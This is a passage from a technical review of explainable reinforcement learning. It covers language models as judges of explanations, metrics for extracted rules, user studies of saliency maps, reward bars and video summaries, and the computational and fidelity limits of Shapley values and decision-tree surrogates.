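- Small amounts of noise keep the state close to a real one. They show only how the agent responds to small changes, and even a little noise can turn a leg sensor's 0 into an impossible 0.1.

The saliency benchmark instead recommends asking only which objects' presence mattered to the agent. Pac-Man has a black background, so covering an object in black effectively deletes it. In a game with a different background, the same patch would have a different effect. Asking this narrower question seems the most practical approach, because every way of removing a feature puts something in its place, and researchers have to choose what.

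### Language models as judges

Explanations in words are harder to score automatically because the same reason can be expressed in many ways. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the scoring. Seven language models first explained individual actions of agents in cart-pole and Lunar Lander. The models usually received the state, the action, a description of the environment, and importance scores from Integrated Gradients.

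Experts gave each explanation 0 to 2 points for soundness and 0 to 2 for fidelity. An explanation counted as sound if it correctly described the action's effects and connected them to the agent's goal. It counted as faithful if it mentioned the inputs with the highest importance scores. Unsound explanations got 0 for fidelity, so the two scores were usually similar. The table shows average soundness in Lunar Lander for four of the models.

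| Model | Single attempt | With critique and revision | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

In the second column, each model criticised, revised and scored its own explanations over four rounds. For the third column, the researchers trained the models on 500 examples per environment, which o1-preview wrote and people checked. Small models gained most from this training. All four models date from 2024, and the test covered only 15 states per environment, so the ranking matters less today than how well the scoring worked.

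Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) then scored 198 Lunar Lander explanations, with the majority deciding. The majority score matched the experts' for 76% of the explanations on soundness and 72% on fidelity. But the experts had given full marks to 75% of the explanations for soundness and 71% for fidelity, so a judge that always gave full marks would have matched them almost as often.

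Weighted kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Weighted kappa was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, although the paper's abstract gives 0.77.

The judges identified about two thirds of the 38 unsound explanations, but gave full marks to 18% of them. They recognised only 1 of the 12 that the experts considered partly sound. When the researchers added explanations with deliberate mistakes, the judges caught 76 of 95 unsound ones.

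Belouadah and colleagues found two main causes for the judges' errors on partly correct explanations. The judges tended to give full marks to fluent texts that contained some correct statements, even if the rest was vague. They also treated harmless differences in wording, such as "assists" instead of "increases" rightward movement, as contradictions. This second problem largely disappeared when the judge and the explaining model came from the same company. The researchers suggest that future studies could give such judges more weight, but this would be risky because models with similar tendencies may also make the same mistakes.

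The judges ranked the explaining models in much the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for soundness. The judges are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular explanation is right.

Even a perfect judge would not show that an explanation is true of the agent. The fidelity score compares the text with the importance scores from Integrated Gradients, so a text that repeats incorrect importance scores still gets the maximum score. Soundness mainly concerns how the engines move the craft and why that helps it land. An explanation can get this right without giving the agent's actual reason, as with causal models of the environment.

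### Measures for logic rules

In July 2026, Veronese and colleagues proposed four user-independent measures for evaluating the logic rules they extract from agents' behaviour. They argue that XRL relies too heavily on user studies, which can give different results for different groups of people.

The activation rate shows how often the rules account for an action a when the agent takes it:

α(a) = (times the agent takes a and the rules call for a) / (times the agent takes a)

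The warehouse robots' rules scored just under 30% on this measure. A rule such as "always move forward" would score 100% for moving forward, so researchers would also need to calculate how often the agent takes an action when the rules call for it. A rate can also be low because there are few examples. In the game with two guards, the attacker's rates for moving up and down fell to zero because it had almost stopped making these moves.

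Feature coverage is the share of all conditions in the rules that mention a given feature f:

φ(f) = (conditions that mention f) / (all conditions)

Since this only counts mentions, the researchers also checked how much the rules depend on each feature. They randomly swapped values, such as changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they swapped what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, and least when they swapped the other robot's position. This feature-removal test was run only on the rules, so a feature that matters little to them could still matter to the robot.

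The last two measures compare two sets of rules. Both use the formula

distance = 1 − |X₁ ∩ X₂| / |X₁ ∪ X₂|

which is 0 if the sets X₁ and X₂ are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For syntactic distance, the sets contain the conditions under which each set of rules calls for a given action. For semantic distance, they contain the actions that the rules recommend in the same state. If one set of rules recommends moving forward or turning left, and the other only moving forward, the semantic distance is 1 − ½ = 0.5.

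The two distances can change differently during training. As the warehouse robots' rules became more alike, only the semantic distance fell clearly, though not for the action of turning right. Someone who compared only the text of the rules would have missed the change.

These measures still depend on people, because researchers choose the facts that the rules can mention. They also don't measure whether anyone can understand the rules, since several hundred long rules could have a high activation rate. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, experiments with people would first have to show that explanations with better scores are more useful. Veronese and colleagues leave combining their measures with user evaluations to future work.

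## Do explanations help people understand the agent?

An explanation can be perfectly accurate about the agent and still be useless to the person reading it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and most XRL studies don't include any. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they discussed in 2022. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of that survey found them in 16 of 74. The larger reviews by Bekkemoen and Saulières found user studies in almost the same share of papers.

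| Review | Papers counted | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues, 2022 version | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Milani and colleagues, later version | 74 | 16 | 22% |
| Bekkemoen | 189 | 42 | 22% |
| Saulières | 238 | 55 | 23% |

The reviews overlap, and their counts don't show what the user studies measured. Dorsch and Moll (2025) reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. Bekkemoen says user studies differ so much in design that their results are hard to compare.

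### What people report and what they can do

Many user studies ask participants to rate an explanation for clarity, trust or satisfaction, usually on a five-point scale. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls such ratings subjective, arguing that they reveal only people's opinions and can depend on how a question is worded and who answers it. An objective measure records what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's behaviour. The two kinds of measure can give different results. In the StarCraft II study by Madumal and colleagues, causal explanations improved participants' predictions but not their trust.

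Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings. People may not use an explanation they dislike, and comparing ratings with performance shows whether users' confidence is justified. A user who is confident but wrong about an agent may be worse off than one who received no explanation.

One paper proposes several tasks for measuring what people can do. Its example is a small grid world in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

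| Task | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the soldier move north or attack? | The answer is easy to check | One action reveals little about a long plan |
| Identify the goal | Is the soldier trying to protect a farmer, or only to kill skeletons? | The agent's reward function gives the right answer | Researchers need several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
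| Identify the sub-goal | Is the soldier heading for the nearest bridge? | The answer is informative even in long episodes | There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change that alters the action | Would the soldier act differently if the farmer stood closer? | The answer is easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Work with the agent | Does a person playing the farmer score higher with explanations? | The score is easy to measure | A team can do well without explanations |

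Researchers have mostly used the first task, as in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *xSRL* (2024), a study with 270 participants, included a question closer to the third. Participants had to say whether an agent acted to reach its goal, avoid a risky area or respond to an attack.

Each task is also unsuitable for testing explanations that contain its answer. If an explanation names the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action tests only whether they read the explanation. A counterfactual explanation similarly contains the answer to the fourth task. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a "no explanation" condition in every study, because people may be able to guess the answer from the situation alone.

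A related problem arises if participants can consult a copy of the policy. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) give people a readable surrogate of an Atari agent and ask them to use it to work out the agent's action. In a separate task, participants watch the original agent and the surrogate play, and rate how much they trust each. The first task shows whether people can follow the surrogate, which is necessary for it to be useful, but not whether they could predict the agent without it.

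### Identifying a goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues tested the second task, identifying the goal. They trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue and harmless.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step alive.
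- **Lose a life:** minus 0.5 points for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers recruited 100 people online from North America and the UK. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method:

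- **Dataset similarity** shows a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training.
- **TRD summarisation** describes, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- **Optimal action description** states the agent's next action in a sentence.
- **SARFA** shows a saliency map for the next action.

In the table, "confident" includes answers that participants marked as confident or very confident. The last column is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

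| Method | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Reported understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| TRD summarisation | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Optimal action description | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average. With 400 guesses, any result between about 21% and 29% would be unsurprising, so the last two methods did no better than guessing. TRD summarisation did better overall, but mainly because of one goal. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one whose expected rewards were negative, so they could identify it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

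The action descriptions also did well for only one goal, survival, with 46.5% accuracy. Participants chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, though it was the correct answer in only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than to die. If so, the high accuracy for survival partly reflects what people expected before they read the explanation.

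With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, participants most often thought it was to eat dots. The researchers suggest that the network relies on different parts of the screen than people would for the same goal. A person who sees highlighted dots may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, although the network could be using them for something else.

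Even with the videos, participants identified some goals much more accurately than others. Accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts, but 40.5% for the one that ate dots. Participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunter slightly more often than they recognised it, perhaps because both eat many dots on their way through the maze.

Participants were often overconfident. They were confident in more than half of their answers based on action descriptions, but only 28% of those answers were correct. Of the 48 answers they marked "very confident", 21% were correct. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

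Participants' reported understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the action descriptions almost as highly as the videos, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. They gave TRD summarisation the lowest rating, but their accuracy with it was the second highest. A sentence such as "Ms. Pacman moves left" is easy to understand, which may be why people thought it had helped them. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on ratings to tell whether an explanation works. They report that in two earlier studies, including the one that tested GANterfactual-RL, participants also performed poorly despite high confidence.

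The comparison between methods is less conclusive. SARFA and the action descriptions explain a single action, so a question about long-term goals doesn't test them on what they were designed for. The videos had an advantage on that question, because someone who watches Ms. Pacman chase blue ghosts can see her goal. No condition used ordinary clips of the agent, so it is unclear whether choosing a similar situation from training made any difference. The two most accurate methods also came from the lead author's earlier work. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions.

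### Reward bars and saliency maps for non-experts

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reported better results with reward decomposition. Anderson and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects on a map. The agent had learned separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a town.

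One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, and a fourth saw both. Everyone began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded these descriptions.

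People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars also had a significant effect in a comparison of everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The predictions showed no such benefit. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best group varied from one decision to the next. In four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, which left little room for explanations to help. In three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. In one of those three, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had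 seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Raw numbers may not be the best way to teach people a complex policy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) notes that earlier research found that numerical rewards and costs overwhelmed people, and describes an alternative in which people watch demonstrations that gradually get harder.

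The better descriptions may partly reflect what the reward bars displayed. One of the four basic ideas that earned marks was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this, 36 had seen the bars, which show the agent's predicted scores. People could repeat that idea without much insight into how the agent weighs one reward against another.

Another result is harder to dismiss in this way. Eight participants noticed that the agent expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. This was a real flaw in its estimates. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random while exploring during training, and its Q-values still included those penalties. All eight were among the roughly 60 participants who had seen the reward bars. That is a small minority, but a developer would want to know about such a flaw, and it would be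 hard to notice from the agent's actions alone.

### Choosing clips or adding saliency maps

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of improving video summaries. The researchers recruited 133 people through Mechanical Turk and trained three Pacman agents. One played for the normal score, one was rewarded only for power pills, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

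Each summary contained five clips. Two groups saw clips drawn at random from the agent's play, and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which is designed to pick important and varied situations. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps laid over the game. Before starting, participants played Pacman and had to pass quizzes about the rules and the videos.

In the first task, participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. In the second, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the one that scored higher. Guessing would pick the higher scorer 50% of the time.

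| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Better-chosen clips helped people identify the important objects, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without saliency maps (p = 0.014).

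Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. The rise from 54% to 65% with random clips came closest to significance (p = 0.062). With the same clips, people who saw the maps had a lower average object score. The researchers appear to have tested only for improvements, so their analysis could not show whether this difference was more than chance.

The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies, though neither score showed this. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those with saliency maps wrote somewhat better descriptions, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). More of them noticed that the agents mostly paid attention to the area around Pacman. Still, most people who saw the maps never mentioned them when justifying their answers, and some commented that the highlighting was not useful.

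In one part of this study, the object task, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were more satisfied and also performed better. Satisfaction ratings are therefore not always misleading, but the study could only show this because it also measured performance.

### Solving chess puzzles

SARFA did no better than guessing in Ms. Pacman, but it had much better results in an earlier study by its developers. Puri and colleagues asked 40 chess players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, the level of a good club player, to solve 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came either on its own or with a saliency map from one of three methods, explaining the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish.

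| Saliency map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

SARFA's maps made players more accurate and faster, while maps from the two older methods seem to have hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues observed that the blurring method's maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. Players given the maps of Iyer and colleagues solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without maps and took longer, although Puri and colleagues describe these maps as marginally better than none.

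These players used the maps as hints. Stockfish plays far better than they do, so a map that marks the pieces involved in its move narrows the search for the right answer. Solving a puzzle with this help doesn't show that the players understood how Stockfish chooses moves, or that they could predict its next move without a map.

### Working with an agent

Explanations can also be useful if they help people work with an agent. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this with 38 people in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup. The agent has one policy that picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and others that carry it out. The explanations were text or spoken messages naming the subtask the agent had picked, so they described a real step in its decision-making.

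Explanations did not significantly affect the teams' performance over four sessions, although people who received them tended to improve faster. Spoken explanations significantly weakened the bond participants reported with the agent, while written ones did not. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech leads people to expect a real partner, but this agent only reacts to the current situation and may change its subtask at any moment.

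With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on performance. The explanations may also have contained little new information, since a player can often see that the agent is walking towards the onions. Many participants were experienced gamers, who might need less help.

In an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues, which Fernandes and Sardinha summarise, novices did better when the agent told them what it was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations, possibly because the extra information distracted them. People gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves, whether or not the explanations improved performance.

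*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies a different kind of cooperation, in which people correct a robot arm by demonstrating what it should do. An explanation tells them which feature the robot has not learned to handle properly, such as its distance from a laptop. The user study tests whether people give better demonstrations with this explanation than when they watch the robot and work out the problem themselves. This is close to measuring whether explanations improve decisions, which Dorsch and Moll found was rarely done.

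### Why do the results differ?

SARFA's contrasting results show that the usefulness of a saliency map depends heavily on the task, so neither result can be generalized to all saliency maps. In chess, players used the map to answer a question about one move, and they already knew what each highlighted piece could do. In Ms. Pacman, people had to look at the pixels that mattered for a single move and infer a goal that might take hundreds of moves to achieve.

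Some explanations also gave away part of the answer. The chess maps highlighted the pieces involved in the winning move, and the minus sign in TRD summarisation identified one of the goals. Anderson and colleagues avoided this in their prediction task by showing each explanation only after people had answered. This was a stricter test of whether people had learned how the agent behaves, and the explanations brought no consistent benefit. Whether giving away the answer is a flaw depends on the purpose. A good hint may be enough for someone who will always have the explanation available, but someone who has to anticipate a self-driving car's next move needs knowledge that carries over to new situations.

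Expertise also affects how much explanations help, but not always in the same direction. Experts can interpret details that would mean little to others, as the chess players probably did, but they may also have less to gain, as in the Minecraft study. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people with AI training seemed to benefit more from saliency maps when choosing between agents. But only 17 such people did that task, four or five in each group, so this could easily be chance.

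Differences in training could explain some of the weak results. Anderson and colleagues' participants had a two-hour laboratory session, while those in the goal study typically took 14 minutes to go through all four methods. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people judged whether a saliency map belonged to a Pacman video they had just seen. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people found the search tool ASQ-IT easier to use after some practice. But practice is not always enough, since Anderson and colleagues' participants didn't get better at predicting the agent.

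Finally, the studies compared explanations with different alternatives. Huber and colleagues used random clips, and Puri and colleagues used puzzles without a map. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a baseline summary, and its 20 participants were better able to answer questions about how several agents coordinate when they had the explanations instead. Towers and colleagues compared their results only with the 25% expected from guessing, although their action descriptions came close to the "no explanation" condition that Gyevnar and Towers recommend. Beating chance is weak evidence that an explanation helped if people can work out the answer from the game itself. In Anderson and colleagues' study, guessing would also have been right 25% of the time, but people without any explanation sometimes reached 75%.

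## What happens when a method meets a larger task?

A method still works on a larger task if a computer can still produce the explanation, the explanation still matches the agent, and people can still use it. A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a computer might quickly fit a decision tree that imitates the agent well but has too many comparisons, perhaps thousands, for anyone to take in. A short summary of the same agent could be easy to read but wrong.

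### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values need a calculation for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. The table assumes that each calculation takes a thousandth of a second.

| Task | Inputs | Subsets | Time to explain one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 0.016 seconds |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 256 | 0.26 seconds |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 16,777,216 | 4.7 hours |

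At this rate, explaining every action in a 1,600-step walker episode would take about 310 days. It could take much longer, because each calculation is an average over many states. To explain the expected return, researchers also need a separate estimate for each subset of inputs in each state. Even a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, requires 13,568 estimates (256 subsets × 53 states).

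Sampling reduces the computation by averaging each input's contribution over a limited number of random orders. For the walker, 100 orders take about 2,500 calculations, or 2.5 seconds. Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that these estimates converge to the exact values as the number of samples grows.

However, the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. If an input's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the average over 100 orders is typically off by about 0.02. Reducing this to 0.002 takes 10,000 orders. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for a Shapley value of 0.4, but it could reverse the ranking of two inputs with values of 0.05 and 0.04.

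Sampling also has to start again for every new state and whenever the policy changes. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains neural networks to estimate the values, a method called FastSVERL. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from some of the inputs, and another learns Shapley values from those predictions. In the small Mastermind game, where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which still allows typical errors of up to 0.1. Networks trained on another network's estimates were less accurate than those trained on exact values. Replacing the first network with sampled states removed this added error and halved the training time.

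The researchers also tried Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 inputs, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. The amount of training hardly changed as the games grew. But nobody can calculate the exact values for games this large, so the accuracy of these explanations is unknown. A small training error for the second network shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates. Continuous inputs, like the walker's, also make it hard to average over states that match the known inputs, because recorded states rarely share exactly the same values.

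### Do surrogates still match the agent?

Fitting a decision tree takes much less computation. In *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026), it took about 5 seconds for Mountain Car, which has two inputs, and 15 seconds for Half Cheetah, which has 17. But a tree of limited size may not be able to do what the agent does.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, used the same method on ten tasks, allowing each tree up to 1,024 leaves, or end points. The table shows six of them. Swimmer and Walker2d are simulated robots.

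| Task | Inputs | Agent's return | Tree's return | Tree as share of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 | 98% |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Lunar Lander, four actions | 8 | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | 8 | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| Half Cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The trees also came fairly close to the agents on the other four tasks, all small control problems. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the large losses on Half Cheetah and Walker2d. A larger tree might do better, but a tree with 1,024 leaves is already too large to read. For cart-pole, they could cut the tree to six leaves without losing performance.

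Smaller surrogates show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 of them, including trees with 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas and very small neural networks. These almost always matched the agent on classic control tasks, but on average fell short on MuJoCo robots and Atari games. Some solved Half Cheetah or Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

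However, a tree can count as having "solved" a task despite a large loss in return. Kohler and colleagues set the threshold for Half Cheetah at 3,000 points, which the tree in the table would pass easily even though it lost 44% of its agent's return.

A task's structure, as well as its number of inputs, affects how hard it is to summarise, so a large task with a simple structure can be easier to explain than a smaller but more irregular one. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decision trees to represent a shield, which blocks unsafe moves. When holes covered about 15% of the grid, the trees stayed small even on very large grids. At 20%, the trees grew, because the holes were closer together and more squares had several holes around them.

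On some tasks, people can still follow one decision but not the whole policy. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent in a team has 50 inputs. Its decision tree contains about 1,800 comparisons if one decision takes at most 15, and about 4,200 if one decision takes at most 20.

More flexible rules can make a surrogate shorter. ORCAID's conditions can combine several inputs, and its rules calculate an action instead of naming a fixed one. Two such rules matched the original agent's performance in Mountain Car. But the researchers tested ORCAID only on tasks with at most 17 inputs, and they expect that larger tasks may require reducing the number of inputs first. Saulières describes another tree with combined conditions that has only 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates, which would still be 11,000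 parameters for a network with a million.

### When agreement and return diverge

In the ReShap study, Qian and colleagues compared two surrogates, decision trees and logistic regression, which scores each action using a weighted sum of the inputs. They tested both on agents trained with the standard algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C. The table shows how much of each agent's return the surrogates kept. It leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they always took the same action, which made them trivial to imitate.

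| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% |
| Ms. Pacman, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The trees did better on the Atari games, which use screen images, than on Lunar Lander. However, a neural network had already reduced the screen to 16 numbers, and the tree only had to imitate what the agent did with them, so this result doesn't show that trees can handle images. The researchers also show readers trees cut to three levels, while the results come from the full trees.

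For the DQN lander, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states, and logistic regression did so in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half the agent's return, and logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found similar mismatches in Atari games. One surrogate with 82.9% agreement played poorly, while another with 54.7% played better than its agent.

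One reason is that small errors can add up over an episode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that the surrogate with the smallest average error did not always earn the most reward. In a task where the agent balances two linked poles, slight differences in force had a large effect on stability.

A surrogate can also outperform a complex agent. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a decision tree earned 23.3% more reward than the network it imitated and kept the simulated grid running for about 22% more steps. The tree may be the better controller, but to get such different results, it must sometimes have acted differently from the network.

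### Errors in the list of objects

Kohler and colleagues gave their surrogates a ready-made list of the objects in each Atari game instead of the screen. For a camera image or an unfamiliar game, somebody would have to build a detector, and its mistakes would carry over into the explanation. For example, if the detector misses a ghost, the tree might send Pacman straight towards it, with "no ghost nearby" as the stated reason. If a detector locates each of five objects correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the whole list is correct in only about 90% of frames (0.98⁵).

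A detector that makes no errors can also leave out something the agent uses. In the Amidar experiments by Atrey and colleagues, agents depended on the displayed score. If the detector listed only the player and the enemies, a surrogate using that list could not reveal this dependence. It might attribute the agent's moves to an enemy whose position happened to change along with the score.

When a network learns the features, nobody has to list them by hand, but they may have no names. One explanation in ReShap is that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above a threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This correctly describes a path through the tree, but a player learns nothing from it about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues hope to use models trained on images and text to give the features meanings. Such a model could assign the wrong name, so researchers would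 have to check the names as well as the tree.

### From MiniGrid to Crafter

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim and colleagues apply one approach to a simple environment and a more complex one. Their example is a robot that takes the long way round a wall because the short way passes near stairs.

To identify the stairs as the reason, the method trains an additional network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c:

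U_c(s, a) is moved towards |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value bars remove the minus sign from penalties, so the predictor for the stairs gives a high value near the stairs. The maximum is calculated as if the agent will head for this source, much as in the HRA algorithm. The value therefore shows how close the stairs are rather than how likely the robot is to fall. To answer a user's question, the method simulates the agent's route and the route the user expected, then compares the influences along both.

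The first test used MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent had to reach a green square while avoiding either blue squares or purple circles, and participants did not know which were dangerous. The researchers divided 81 people into four groups. Everyone predicted whether the agent would go up or down in three layouts. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and any explanation. The first prediction was always wrong by design, so only the other two counted.

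| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 18 of 21 people (86%) |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The experiential explanations named the dangerous objects, which people could then look for in a new layout. These explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the other two types. The result shows that people could apply what they learned about the dangerous objects elsewhere, but it does not show that they could follow a long plan.

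The second environment, Crafter, is a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent must gather materials and build tools before it can dig up a diamond. The researchers trained 15 influence predictors instead of two, for goals such as collecting wood and dangers such as losing health. Each explanation covered the action being explained and the next five steps, and named the strongest influences. According to one explanation, the agent fetched wood from a sparse forest and could then concentrate on a table, a stone pickaxe and stones, whereas a denser forest would have exposed it to zombies.

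The study's preprint reports an automatic check for Crafter, but no participant scores. It also lists replacement pictures for the game's objects, such as ducks for zombies, which would make it harder for people to rely on what they know about Minecraft. The MiniGrid scores don't show whether people could use the longer Crafter explanations.

The automatic checks in the two environments measured different things. In MiniGrid, the combined influences identified the agent's action 72% of the time overall, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1. These predictors used γ = 0.5, which halves an influence with every step, so the 83% figure mainly covers states within about four steps of the goal or a danger. Such states made up at least a fifth of the small room but would be much rarer in a large world.

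In Crafter, the researchers added up the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones, and compared the result with the agent's own estimate of future reward. Over nine runs on the same map, the average error was 3.13%. This result isn't better than 72% agreement, because a small error in value can change the preferred action. A 3% error is enough to reverse the order of two actions worth 50 and 49.5. Errors in the 15 predictors can also cancel out, so an accurate total doesn't show that each influence is right.

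### Too many actions to explain

A user who spent ten seconds on each step's explanation would need almost three hours for a 1,000-step Lunar Lander episode. With Shapley values, the user would have to read 8,000 numbers. Explanations in early studies already gave people too much information, which Hickling and colleagues describe as a main conclusion of Wells and Bednarz's review.

Even a user who read all 300 explanations might not learn why the episode ended as it did. If the lander slowly drifts away from the pad, each engine firing may make sense given the craft's position and speed at that moment, but the separate explanations would not show which decisions caused it to miss.

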